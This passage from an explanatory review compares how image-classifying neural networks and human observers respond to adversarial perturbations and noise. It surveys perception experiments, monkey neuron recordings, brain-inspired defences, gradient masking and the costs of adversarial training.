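| A cat picture perturbed to be more cat-like for networks, and the same picture perturbed to be less cat-like | 3 to 5 points | One perturbation may just sharpen the picture and the other blur it |
| A picture of another object perturbed towards "cat", and the same picture with that perturbation flipped left to right | 5 to 7 points | One version may look more distorted |
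| A picture of another object perturbed towards "cat", and the same picture perturbed towards "truck" | 5 to 7 points | The question makes little sense to participants |

People found the adversarial version in the second experiment more distorted than the flipped one, although a further test indicated that they weren't choosing on that basis. The third experiment gives stronger evidence. Participants saw the same kind of pair throughout, but in some blocks of trials they were asked which version looked more like a cat, and in others which looked more like a truck. Their answers changed with the question, whereas a general preference for the cleaner or the more distorted version would have led to the same choice for both questions.

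The effect grew with the size of the perturbation but was detectable even at 2 steps. At that size, people in the third experiment chose between two nearly identical pictures and made the predicted choice 52% of the time. That rate would result if the perturbation decided 4% of the choices and people guessed on the rest. A network that was not used to compute the perturbations made the predicted choice 85.3% of the time. When Veerabadran and colleagues instead asked people to name a single altered picture, people made few errors even at 16 steps.

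A shift this small is easy to miss. In *Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples in deep neural networks* (2019), Han, Yoon and colleagues showed 14 people pictures for 300 milliseconds each while scanning their brains. The adversarial perturbations made a network classify every picture as a gibbon, but people's accuracy stayed between 96.6% and 99.2% whether the pictures were clean, adversarially perturbed or covered in Gaussian noise. However, people only had to report when two pictures in a row were both animate or both inanimate. Half of the pictures showed human or animal faces, and anyone who mistook one of these for a gibbon would still have answered correctly because both are animate.

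People's brain activity did depend on the type of noise. Their activity patterns for adversarially perturbed pictures resembled a network's patterns for clean pictures, while their patterns for pictures with Gaussian noise did not. Han and colleagues suggest that the early visual areas register the perturbation and that later processing corrects for it. But people's patterns for clean pictures didn't resemble the network's patterns for the same pictures, so the resemblance for perturbed pictures is hard to interpret.

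### Guessing a network's answer

Zhou and Firestone asked people to predict the label a network had given a picture. Five of their eight experiments used nonsense images, such as coloured patterns or images resembling television static, that networks confidently classify as familiar objects. The others used visibly altered digits, photographs with a small noisy patch in one corner, and computer-drawn objects with misleading textures.

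When people chose between the network's label for a nonsense image and a random one, they picked the network's label 74% of the time. When they chose from 48 labels, 88% of participants agreed with the network more often than expected by chance. The result was similar when people simply had to say what the image was. Zhou and Firestone concluded that people and networks respond to some of the same features.

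Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed these data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* and found much weaker agreement. The 88% is the share of participants who counted as agreeing with the network, not the share of answers that matched. Participants counted as agreeing if they matched the network on at least two of the 48 images, and half of those who matched it once were also included. By that measure, about 45% of participants would agree with the network if they all guessed at random. Average agreement was about 10%, compared with 2% for guessing, and none of the 335 participants in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the network on at least half of the images.

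Dujmović and colleagues then changed the alternative labels. One image contained a bright orange curve, which a network classified as a volcano. "Volcano" is an easy guess next to three random labels, so they offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" instead, which can also have a glowing orange curve. Across ten such images, participants agreed with the network 49.8% of the time with random alternatives and 28.5% with competing ones, where guessing would give 25%. The network had chosen from 1,000 labels with over 99% confidence.

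Agreement also depended on the image. When the team generated new static-like images with a standard attack, people matched them to the network's labels no better than chance. The team also selected 20 images on which at least nine out of ten networks agreed. When the other label options for these images were competitive, people chose the networks' label less often than chance.

Dujmović and colleagues picked the competing labels by eye to resemble the images, which partly explains the low agreement. Zhou and Firestone had used a less selective control, the network's second choice, and people still preferred the first choice about 62% of the time. The two sets of results are compatible if many of these images contain a colour, curve or texture that suggests a group of objects to people but is enough to make a network choose one of them.

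Guessing tasks can show whether people can find a hint of the network's label in an image, but not whether they mistake the image for that object. Zhou and Firestone illustrate the same distinction with a cloud that looks like a dog without appearing to be one. A network's output can't reflect this distinction because the network must give a label. Zhou and Firestone also doubt that anyone could find the gibbon in Goodfellow and colleagues' altered panda photograph, even with a short list of options, and they attribute this to the limits of eyesight. Dujmović and colleagues reply that eyesight can't be the main explanation for the difference between people and networks, because some attacks recolour or rotate an object, and people see these changes clearly but ignore them.

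### Perturbations that change people's answers

Perturbations affected people much more when researchers computed them on adversarially trained networks. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with adversarially trained versions. The 119 participants, recruited online, saw each picture for 200 milliseconds without a noise mask and chose one of nine animal categories.

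Perturbations of ℓ2 size 30 computed on the ordinary network had almost no effect on people. Perturbations of the same size from an adversarially trained network led people to choose a category other than the original about 90% of the time. When the perturbations were designed to produce a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the effect doesn't depend on a brief glimpse.

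The perturbation changed what people reported seeing, but it was larger than the crocodile conjecture allows, which is an ℓ2 size of at most 3.9. A size of 30 is an average change of about 0.077 per value, or 20 steps on the 0-to-255 scale.

Guo and colleagues had already objected to experiments in this range. They cite earlier work showing that an ℓ2 size above 20 is enough to change people's answers by pasting in a new object. The typical distance between two ImageNet photographs is about 130, so a perturbation of size 30 can replace a square of roughly 50 by 50 pixels, about 5% of a photograph's area, with part of another photograph. Gaziv and colleagues compared their perturbations with a simpler method, which blended the whole picture with one from the intended category. Blending had no measurable effect at the same size, so the computed perturbations use their limited size more efficiently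 than blending does. But this comparison doesn't test pasting, which concentrates the change in one place.

Adversarial perturbations are also hard to define for people, because they have to cause a mistake, and people's own judgement normally settles what a picture shows. If most people see a bird after looking for 800 milliseconds, the altered picture may now be a picture of a bird. Elsayed and colleagues noted in 2018 that anyone trying to fool people without a time limit would need a better standard of truth than human labels. Gaziv and colleagues count an answer as wrong if it differs from the original photograph's category. This measures how much people's answers changed, but doesn't show that people were mistaken.

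People, too, are clearly more vulnerable to perturbations in some directions than to random ones. Gaziv and colleagues estimate that random perturbations up to size 30 leave human object recognition intact. In the 2017 laboratory experiment, people still correctly identified 46% of low-contrast pictures with noise of size 78. With these computed perturbations of size 30, only about 10% of people's answers matched the original category. The tasks differed, so this comparison is rough. The smallest perturbation that can change a person's answer may be much smaller than 30, because these perturbations were computed on a network used as a substitute for the person. People typically needed a perturbation about twice as large to be disrupted as much as a second network with the same training.

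### Single neurons in the monkey brain

Guo and colleagues came closer to attacking a brain directly. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway that recognises objects. They couldn't compute gradients through the brain itself, so they built a network model of the sites and used it to compute a perturbation for each one. They showed the monkey each altered picture for 100 milliseconds, used the recorded responses to improve the model, and repeated the process over six days.

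The researchers measured a site's sensitivity as the largest change in its response that a perturbation of a given size produced, divided by the normal variation of its responses across clean pictures. The sites were about ten times less sensitive than individual units in the last internal layer of an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in adversarially trained networks. The neurons' true sensitivity must be at least as high as measured, since a better model would produce stronger perturbations. For perturbations of size 1, the effect grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth.

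For example, a site might normally respond strongly to some categories and weakly to dogs. A perturbation could make it respond to a dog picture as strongly as to its preferred categories. The perturbation size needed for this averaged 4.0 but varied considerably between sites. At size 10, the average response was 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the most preferred categories. The altered pictures usually didn't look like members of the preferred categories.

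Even perturbations of size 1 affected the sites, although people could hardly detect them. For comparison, changing a single pixel from black to white is a perturbation of size 1.73. Guo and colleagues offer two explanations for why the sites are sensitive while people seem robust. Either human recognition is less robust than it seems, or the brain corrects errors when it combines the responses of many neurons. The experiment doesn't show which is right, because each perturbation targeted only one site and the monkey didn't have to recognise anything.

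The table compares the sizes of these perturbations on one scale, for a 224 by 224 pixel photograph. Where a study limited the ℓ∞ size, the table gives the largest ℓ2 size that the limit allows.

| Perturbation | ℓ2 size | Change per value, in steps of the 0-to-255 scale | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, visibility test | 1 | 0.7 | People can hardly detect it |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, smallest | 3.0 | 2 | People make the predicted choice 52% of the time instead of 50% |
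| Wichmann and Geirhos, altered bananas | 3.9 | 2.6 | ResNet-50 answers "African crocodile" |
| Guo and colleagues, monkey neurons | 4.0 | 2.6 | A site responds to a non-preferred picture as to a preferred one |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, largest | 24 | 16 | People still name most pictures correctly |
| Gaziv and colleagues, from an adversarially trained network | 30 | 20 | About 90% of people's answers leave the original category |
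| Elsayed and colleagues, brief displays | 49 | 32 | People make 4 to 9 points more errors than with the flipped version |

The largest perturbation affected people much less than the one of size 30, so the network used to compute a perturbation can matter more than its size. Ordinary networks can fail on perturbations far smaller than those in the table. The nearest error Ford and colleagues found for a panda photograph was at a distance of 0.024, over a thousand times smaller than the perturbations that changed people's answers.

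### Whether geometry implies that people have tiny adversarial perturbations

Veerabadran and colleagues note that Ford and colleagues' argument from errors in noise may apply to people, since people also make errors. None of these studies quantifies the argument for people, so the calculation below is an illustration, not a published result.

Suppose a person misnames a picture on a quarter of noise draws at σ = 0.2. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for any fixed decision rule, then places at least half of the noisy versions within

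−0.2 × Φ⁻¹(0.25) = 0.135

of an error. With n = 150,528, the noise itself has a length of about 78. A change of length 0.135 averages less than a tenth of one grey level per pixel value, well below the size that people could hardly detect in Guo and colleagues' test. The inequality thus seems to imply that an invisible change could make a person misname a typical noisy picture.

But people don't follow a fixed decision rule. Someone who sees the same noisy picture twice may give two different answers, because attention, eye position and neural activity vary between showings. An overall error rate of 25% could come from an observer who always misnames the same quarter of the noisy versions, and the inequality would apply in full to this observer. It could also come from an observer who misnames every noisy version on a random quarter of its showings. This second observer usually names every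 noisy version correctly, so there need not be a nearby picture that they usually misname.

The inequality still applies to the second observer if that person's state is held fixed at a single moment. The person would then misname some picture very close to the one shown. But the person's state would have changed by the next showing, and the same alteration might have no effect. A visible illusion has to work again on a second look, and an error rate in noise doesn't guarantee that a picture with this property exists.

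Real people fall between these two observers, since they partly agree about which pictures are hard. Researchers could measure where a person falls by showing the same noisy pictures many times and counting those that the person misnames at least nine times out of ten. That set of pictures is fixed, so the inequality applies to it. If it contained one noisy version in a hundred, half of all noisy versions would lie within 0.47 of it, or about a third of a grey level per value. Because people's answers vary, their ordinary error rate therefore doesn't show that tiny adversarial perturbations can fool them, but this variability doesn't rule out such perturbations.

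Even if the measurement came out that way, it would apply to pictures that already contain heavy noise. It would extend to clean photographs only if people's decision boundary were roughly flat, which nobody has established.

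## What human vision does differently

Researchers have proposed several features of human vision to explain why people cope with heavy noise and seem unaffected by tiny adversarial perturbations. They usually test a feature by building an imitation of it into a network and measuring accuracy with and without it. This can show that the feature helps a network, but not that it protects people. If the adversarial attack used in the test is too weak, the feature can also seem to help the network when it doesn't.

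### Hidden gradients

Projected gradient descent finds small perturbations only when the gradient points in a useful direction. If a new component makes the gradient zero, random or misleading, the attack fails even though the decision boundary is as close to the input as before. The network then seems more robust than it is, a problem Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described in 2018 as "obfuscated gradients".

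Suppose a network begins by rounding every pixel value to the nearest 0.1. Most tiny changes to a pixel then have no effect on the output, so the computed gradient is zero and gives the attacker no direction. Yet 0.549 rounds to 0.5 and 0.551 rounds to 0.6, so a change of 0.002 can alter the input to the next layer by 0.1. The attacker can recover a useful direction by computing the gradient without the rounding, then testing the result with it. If the network uses a random step instead of rounding, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws.

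An attack that takes many small steps should do at least as much damage as a single step of the same total size, and an attack that uses no gradients should not do better than one that uses them. If either expectation fails, the gradient is probably hidden.

### The range of detail people use

Any picture is a sum of striped patterns, from a few broad stripes to many thin ones. The number of light–dark cycles across the picture is the pattern's spatial frequency. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2023) used critical band masking, a method from hearing research, to find which frequencies people and networks rely on. The method adds noise that contains only a narrow range of frequencies. If a little of this noise stops a person or network from recognising objects, that person or network depends on that range.

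The team turned ImageNet photographs grey, reduced their contrast to 20% and added noise in one of seven frequency bands. Each band was one octave wide, so its highest frequency was twice its lowest. Fourteen people, with no time limit, and 76 networks sorted 1,100 of these pictures into 16 categories. For each band, they found the noise level that reduced accuracy to 50%, then fitted a bell-shaped curve to the results. The curve's width at half its height is the observer's bandwidth.

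People had a bandwidth of 1.0 octave, close to what earlier experiments had found for letters and simple stripes. The networks' bandwidths ranged from 2.3 octaves for a vision transformer to almost 6 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Noise much coarser or finer than the patterns people use therefore harmed networks but not people.

Part of this difference may come from how sensitivity was measured. The strongest noise had σ = 0.16, and the curve-fitting assigned zero sensitivity to any band where an observer still got more than half the pictures right at that level. An observer who tolerates more noise in general will have more bands set to zero, which makes the fitted curve narrower.

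Relying on a narrow band of spatial frequencies could explain much of the lead people had over networks in random noise in 2017, but little of their apparent resistance to adversarial perturbations. People typically rely most on frequencies of about 28 to 56 cycles per picture, a band that contains only about 15% of the power of independent pixel noise in a 224 by 224 grey picture. If a linear classifier whose weights spread evenly over all frequencies used only this band, and its scores on clean pictures stayed the same, its noise tolerance and its worst-case distance would both grow by a factor of 2.6. That would be a large share of people's lead in 2017, when they tolerated about three to six times as much noise as networks. But it would increase a worst-case distance of 0.2 only to about 0.5, and a perturbation of that size is still too small for people to see.

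Among ten versions of ResNet-50 with different amounts of adversarial training, the more robust ones tended to have wider bands, so the measurements don't show that a narrow band protects networks from attack either. The width, centre and peak of the fitted curve together accounted for 66% of the differences in the networks' accuracy under attack, but with only ten networks, three unrelated quantities would account for about a third by chance. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that narrower bands might make networks more robust, but they leave the question of cause open.

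Training against noise also changes which frequencies a network relies on. Photographs vary much more at low frequencies than at high ones, while independent pixel noise is equally strong at all of them, so it obscures fine detail first. For example, Ilyas and colleagues' formula for the best weights could give a weight of 4 to a strong, coarse pattern with a variance of 0.25 within each class, and a weight of 300 to a faint, fine pattern with a variance of 0.0001. Noise with σ = 0.1 adds 0.01 to both variances, which reduces the weights to 3.8 and 3.0.

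*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) reports this shift in trained networks. Both noise training and adversarial training made networks more accurate under high-frequency distortions but less accurate under low-frequency ones, such as fog and reduced contrast. Training can therefore make a network more robust to noise or attack by making it rely more on coarse patterns, without giving it the narrow frequency band that people have.

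### Texture and shape

Small changes to many pixels can alter a texture, such as fur or grain, more easily than they can move an outline. People might therefore be robust because they recognise objects by shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard test of this preference for shape. Its cue-conflict pictures combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. An observer's shape bias is the share of these pictures that the observer classifies by shape.

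Subramanian and colleagues gave the test to their 76 networks. Most scored between 0.1 and 0.2, compared with 0.99 for people. Vision transformers and some convolutional networks trained on very large datasets, including Noisy Student, scored higher. Networks with narrower frequency bands also tended to have a stronger shape bias. Bandwidth alone accounted for 29% of the differences between networks, and all three properties of the fitted curve together accounted for 51%.

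To increase a network's shape bias, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues trained it on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of various paintings, which made texture a poor clue to the label. The network then relied more on shape and became more accurate on many kinds of distorted pictures. However, the repainting also made the training pictures more varied, which can itself improve accuracy in noise, as the cropping, recolouring and blurring used in SimCLR did. The experiment therefore can't show that the preference for shape caused the improvement.

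The evidence is even weaker for adversarial perturbations. Subramanian and colleagues attacked their networks with projected gradient descent, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 0.1. Most of the networks had poor accuracy under this attack. Only strongly adversarially trained ones stood out, even though vision transformers and Noisy Student also had a fairly strong shape bias. A network can classify objects by their outlines, yet thousands of small, coordinated pixel changes can still disrupt how it detects those outlines.

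Recognising shapes is still difficult for many models. ntv's *KI scheitert oft an simplen Silhouetten* (2026), a German news report, describes a study of more than 200 models that often failed on simple silhouettes, which contain no texture. People reliably recognise even a rough silhouette of a cat. In the 2021 comparison by Geirhos and colleagues, the best networks had surpassed people in uniform noise but not on silhouettes, so a network can evidently reach human accuracy in noise without recognising shapes as well as people do.

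### Random activity inside a network

Neurons in the visual cortex respond somewhat differently each time the same picture appears. This internal noise can blur small coordinated changes in the picture.

Suppose a network adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every unit in one layer. Over many showings of a picture, the layer's responses form a cloud around the noise-free response. A perturbation of the picture shifts the centre of this cloud by a distance d. If d is small compared with s, the old and new clouds overlap almost completely, so later layers receive nearly the same range of responses from both pictures. The guarantee from randomized smoothing applies here too, with s as the noise level and d as the size of the perturbation. If the later layers are right on 90% of the noise draws for the clean picture, they are right on more than 78% for the perturbed picture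 when d is half of s, but this share could fall to 24% when d is twice s.

The noise has to be large overall to hide even a small coordinated change. In a layer of 10,000 units, if each unit has independent noise with standard deviation s, the noise vector has a length of about 100s but hides only shifts of about s. The noise also blurs the differences between classes, so it helps only where a perturbation moves the responses much less than a change of object does.

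In 2020, Dapello, Marques and colleagues built networks with internal noise, which they called VOneNets. They replaced the first layers of a standard network with a simulation of the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. The simulation consists of fixed filters that respond to edges and stripes, followed by noise fitted to recordings from monkeys. VOneNets withstood adversarial perturbations better than standard networks, even without adversarial training.

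Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021) investigated why in *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*. In an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the responses to slightly perturbed copies of a picture stayed close together from layer to layer. In a VOneNet they spread out, but noise also spread out the responses to the clean picture. A linear classifier trained to tell the clean responses from the perturbed ones failed more often when the perturbation was weaker or the noise was stronger, as expected if the two sets of responses overlap. Stronger noise also mixed up the responses to different classes, which lowered accuracy on clean pictures.

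The team found the same benefit in hearing. They trained networks to recognise which of 793 words occurred in the middle of a two-second recording, and added Gaussian noise to the output of a simulated ear. With a medium amount of noise, the network was almost as robust to adversarial changes in the sound as an adversarially trained one.

Hidden gradients can't explain all of this gain. Dapello and colleagues averaged eight noisy gradients at each step of the attack on the hearing network. They also tested the network with the noise switched off, so that the gradient was no longer random, and it was still clearly more robust than a network trained without noise. Training with internal noise therefore changed what the later layers learned, and leaving the noise on during the test helped further.

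These results show that internal noise can protect a network, but they are weaker evidence that it does the same in the brain. Noise improved robustness less with ordinary learned filters than with the simulated visual cortex, so the filters seem to matter too. For the hearing network, suitable recordings weren't available, so the team chose the noise level that gave the best robustness. They also added the noise directly after the simulated ear, although real neurons near the sense organs respond much more consistently than neurons in the cortex (Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026, *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*). In Guo and colleagues' experiment, small perturbations strongly affected single sites in a monkey's visual cortex despite any noise there.

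### Noise that varies in the right directions

In the cortex, the random fluctuations of different neurons are often correlated. Preble and colleagues tested whether correlations make internal noise more useful. They trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST and recorded how an attack changed the responses in one of its layers. They then added random noise with the same variances and correlations as those changes, and retrained the later layers on clean pictures. This noise is strongest in the directions the attack uses, so the later layers learn to ignore changes in those directions.

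They compared this noise with two simpler types that had the same total variance. The table shows accuracy under AutoPGD, an automated version of projected gradient descent, with pixel changes of up to 0.1.

| Type of internal noise | Added after the first layer | Added after the second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Variances and correlations from the attack | 49% | 54% |
| Variances from the attack, no correlations | 56% | 37% |
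| Equal variance in every unit, no correlations | 50% | 26% |

Correlations helped a lot in the second layer but not in the first. At a larger perturbation size of 0.166, the network without internal noise got no pictures right.

Correlated noise may get some of its advantage by hiding the gradient from the attacker. Preble and colleagues also used the Square attack, which changes patches of the picture by trial and error and needs no gradient. Against this attack, correlated noise had a much smaller advantage, and only for the largest perturbations. If correlated noise simply moved the decision boundary further away, its advantage should be more similar under both attacks. Any part of the advantage under AutoPGD that an attacker can remove by averaging the gradient over enough noise draws is not real.

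However, internal noise without correlations made the network only slightly more accurate on pictures with random noise, such as Gaussian noise, black and white specks, or snow. Correlated internal noise generally did best on altered pictures, but usually only when the team had measured the correlations on the same kind of alteration. Noise fitted to motion blur, for example, helped little with most other distortions.

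Gaussian noise was the exception, because correlations measured on pictures with Gaussian noise protected the network from adversarial perturbations about as well as correlations measured on attacks. At a perturbation size of 0.04, accuracy was 69% with the noise correlations and 72% with the attack correlations. At 0.18, it was 33% and 25%. This supports Ford and colleagues' view that errors on noisy pictures and adversarial errors are closely related, since random noise was enough to identify the directions in which the network needed protection.

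### Feedback from later stages

In the brain, later visual areas send signals back to earlier ones, while standard image classifiers have no such connections. This feedback could help with noisy images, because a first guess that the picture shows a cat can guide how earlier areas interpret faint edges.

Early experiments suggest that feedback can make neural networks more robust. In *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback*, Huang, Gornet and colleagues (2020) added feedback to convolutional networks. The feedback generated an expected version of the input, and the network revised its answer until the answer and the expected input were consistent. These networks were considerably more robust to adversarial perturbations than networks without feedback. *On the role of feedback in visual processing* (2021) tested predictive coding, a related design in which feedback carries predictions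 and the network corrects its errors. Removing the feedback lowered accuracy in strong noise, especially Gaussian noise. The feedback also helped against multi-step attacks.

In *Sensory Robustness through Top-Down Feedback and Neural Stochasticity in Recurrent Vision Models*, Greco, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2025) made a more controlled comparison. They built three-layer networks that process each CIFAR-10 picture for ten time steps. Some had feedback from the top layer to the bottom one, but all had about 1.6 million adjustable values. The team trained half of each kind with dropout, which randomly silences units during training, here with a probability of one half. They trained ten copies of each of the four versions, because networks of the same design can differ by chance. All four versions reached about 70% accuracy on clean pictures.

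| Training | Effect of feedback in heavy Gaussian noise | Effect of feedback under the stronger adversarial perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Without dropout | Lower accuracy | Higher accuracy |
| With dropout | Higher accuracy | Higher accuracy |

Networks with both feedback and dropout did best on both tests. According to idw's *Brain research* (2026), the press release for the version published in October 2026, Greco had expected feedback alone to be enough. The older predictive-coding networks learned their feedback by reconstructing pictures, while Greco and colleagues trained theirs only to give the right label. This difference may explain why feedback helped the older networks handle noise even without dropout.

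Greco and colleagues suggest that dropout makes a network's activity less stable by stopping units from depending on particular other units, and that feedback then steadies it. In networks with both dropout and feedback, the first layer's responses varied along fewer independent directions after the feedback arrived than before.

Both tests were fairly easy because they used new noise at every time step, so a network could average ten noisy versions of the same picture. Averaging ten independent draws reduces the noise level by a factor of about 3.2. People have no such advantage in the laboratory experiments with noisy pictures, because the grain in a photograph stays the same for as long as they look at it.

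The adversarial perturbations came from a single gradient step on a separate two-layer network. A hidden gradient can't explain the results, because the attack never used the tested networks' gradients. For the same reason, the test doesn't measure the smallest perturbation that would fool them. Perturbations computed directly against those networks would probably do much more damage.

The benefit also seems specific to dropout. In *Feedback Needs Noise*, Maier (2026) describes two controls from the published version. When Gaussian noise on the units' activity replaced dropout, the networks were less robust and feedback gave no advantage. Leaving dropout on during testing lowered the accuracy of every network version. Dropout therefore helped by changing what the networks learned, so we can infer little from these results about the random activity of neurons while a person looks at a picture.

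Experiments also suggest that feedback is not the main reason people used to tolerate noise better than networks. Even with a mask after each picture to limit the time for feedback, people in the 2017 laboratory experiment tolerated several times as much noise as the networks. But the mask may not have blocked all feedback.

### Uneven sampling in the retina

The retina samples the centre of gaze much more densely than the surrounding area, while a standard network receives an even grid of pixels. In *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Vuyyuru, Banburski and colleagues imitated this uneven sampling by resampling each picture around five points of gaze, running a network on each version and averaging the scores. To show how much of the benefit came from averaging alone, they also tested a network that averaged its scores over five evenly sampled regions.

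Another version imitated neurons that respond to areas of different sizes. It cropped four squares of increasing size around each point of gaze, shrank the larger three to the size of the smallest, and processed each square in its own branch of the network.

Uneven sampling and multiple scales both improved accuracy under small adversarial perturbations, by up to about 30 percentage points when pixel values changed by no more than 0.02. Neither made a significant difference for larger perturbations. On clean ImageNet photographs, the network with uneven sampling scored 62.9%, compared with 61.3% for even sampling over five regions and 59.5% for a standard network. The network with multiple scales scored 56.3%.

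This gain probably isn't due to hidden gradients. The team computed the gradient through the whole system, including the resampling, and the gain barely changed when they increased the number of attack steps from 5 to 20. They also tried attacks with up to 1,000 steps. The gain likely arises because one perturbation has to work on five differently sampled versions of the picture, and many of the altered pixels have little weight in some of them.

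The result doesn't show that people are robust for the same reason. A person needs time to look at five points, and in Gaziv and colleagues' experiment, varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference to the effect of perturbations. If combining several glances were important, people should have become noticeably more robust with longer viewing.

### Gap junctions

Neighbouring light-sensitive cells in the retina share electrical current through channels called gap junctions. The current is proportional to the voltage difference between the cells, so it brings their signals closer together and smooths the picture. In *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated this process for 300 milliseconds per picture and passed each cell's peak voltage to a standard network.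 The table shows accuracy on greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures under adversarial attack, with and without salt-and-pepper noise in the training pictures.

| Network behind the filter | One-step attack | Projected gradient descent | One-step attack, after noise training | Projected gradient descent, after noise training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 56.9% | 47.5% | 75.7% | 83.1% |
| VGG19 | 70.9% | 68.4% | 69.9% | 69.1% |
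| Inception V3 | 56.0% | 43.6% | 79.4% | 85.0% |

These figures are higher than the roughly 10% that networks with simpler filters, such as image compression, scored under projected gradient descent, but they may overstate robustness. After noise training, the many-step attack did less damage to ResNet50 and Inception V3 than the one-step attack, which is a warning sign of hidden gradients.

Yue and colleagues also tested the filter by rewriting it as a network of 600 layers, one for each half-millisecond of the simulation, so that the gradient could pass through it. The filter then no longer made the network more robust to the attacks. They concluded that gap junctions probably protect the network by masking the true gradient.

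Smoothing an image by averaging nine neighbouring pixel values cuts independent random noise to a third of its level. But if a perturbation shifts all nine values by the same amount, averaging leaves it unchanged. An attacker who takes the filter into account can therefore choose smoother patterns that pass through it, which random noise almost never forms.

A perturbed picture that fools someone would work whether or not the cortex can send signals back to the retina. Yue and colleagues argue that the filter could still protect people because the human cortex sends no such signals, but the missing pathway would matter only to an attacker who needed it to compute the perturbation. No attacker can compute a gradient through a person's eyes and brain in any case, so some of the apparent robustness of human vision may itself result from a hidden gradient.

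## Whether networks trained for robustness err as people do

Adversarial training is not based on biology, so accuracy under perturbations of a stated size and agreement with people's answers are separate measures of its success. A network can improve greatly on the first and hardly at all on the second.

### Training against the worst perturbation

Ordinary training lowers the error function J on the training pictures as they are. Adversarial training lowers it on the worst version of each picture within a size limit ε:

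min over θ of E[ max over ‖r‖∞ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + r, y) ]

Here E is the average over pictures x with correct labels y, r is the perturbation and θ stands for the weights. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the trainer's. In practice the two alternate:

1. Take a batch of labelled pictures and add a random perturbation within the limit to each.
2. Run projected gradient descent for a few steps to raise the error, leaving the weights alone.
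3. Adjust the weights to lower the error on the perturbed pictures, keeping the original labels.
4. Repeat with new perturbations, because the old ones lose much of their effect once the weights change.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) trained networks on CIFAR-10 using ten attack steps of 2/255, with the total perturbation limited to 8/255. It estimates that each round takes about nine times as much computation as a round of ordinary training. The error function also counts errors on the clean picture, so the trainer can balance accuracy on clean pictures against accuracy on attacked ones.

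Because the attack in step 2 finds only an approximate maximum, researchers test the finished network with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. These can also miss perturbations that fool the network, so the true accuracy may be lower than the published figures.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) report in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* that Swin-L, a large transformer and one of the strongest ImageNet networks, classified 79.7% of clean photographs correctly after adversarial training with a perturbation limit of 4/255. Under AutoAttack with the same limit, it classified 62.3% correctly.

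### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually don't report how well the same design performs without adversarial training. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, made this comparison for 186 robust models from RobustBench, a public ranking. The last column below covers only models with an available figure for exactly the same design, so two of the rows have only nine or ten models each. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

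| Pictures and size limit | Mean accuracy on clean pictures | Mean accuracy under attack | Mean loss of clean accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 |

The loss in ImageNet accuracy may be an underestimate, because for many designs Bunzel took the ordinary network's accuracy from its original training recipe, and newer recipes give better results. Tsipras and colleagues' model predicts some loss, since a network that stops using non-robust features discards useful evidence.

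Accuracy under attack has improved slowly. According to *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, the best CIFAR-10 accuracy against perturbations of up to 8/255 rose from 44% to 71% in about six years. Bartoldson and colleagues raised it to 73.7% in 2024, and the best model in Bunzel's comparison reaches 75.3% under attack and 93.6% on clean images.

### Perturbed pictures that people also misread

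To find out whether larger networks and more data would close the rest of the gap, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million artificial pictures. They then fitted the error to a formula. For training pictures of perfect quality, it is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures and the other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, but E remains. Converted into accuracy, the fit levels off near 90%. Even getting close to that would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024. Their largest training run used somewhat more than 10²¹, so the prediction extends the curve by a factor of hundreds of millions.

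The researchers suspected that the remaining 10% reflected a fault in the test. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of 10,000 test pictures, and three members of the team tried to classify the altered versions of those pictures. Assuming people would classify the other 7,371 correctly, their average accuracy on the whole altered test set would be 90.5%. That implies they correctly classified only about 64% of the pictures that fooled the network.

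GPT-4 served as a fourth observer and classified the same pictures. The team called a picture valid if at least two of the four observers named it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, so the attack had apparently changed the picture to show a different object. The rest were ambiguous. Without the invalid pictures, the network scored 79.5% and people an estimated 96.5%.

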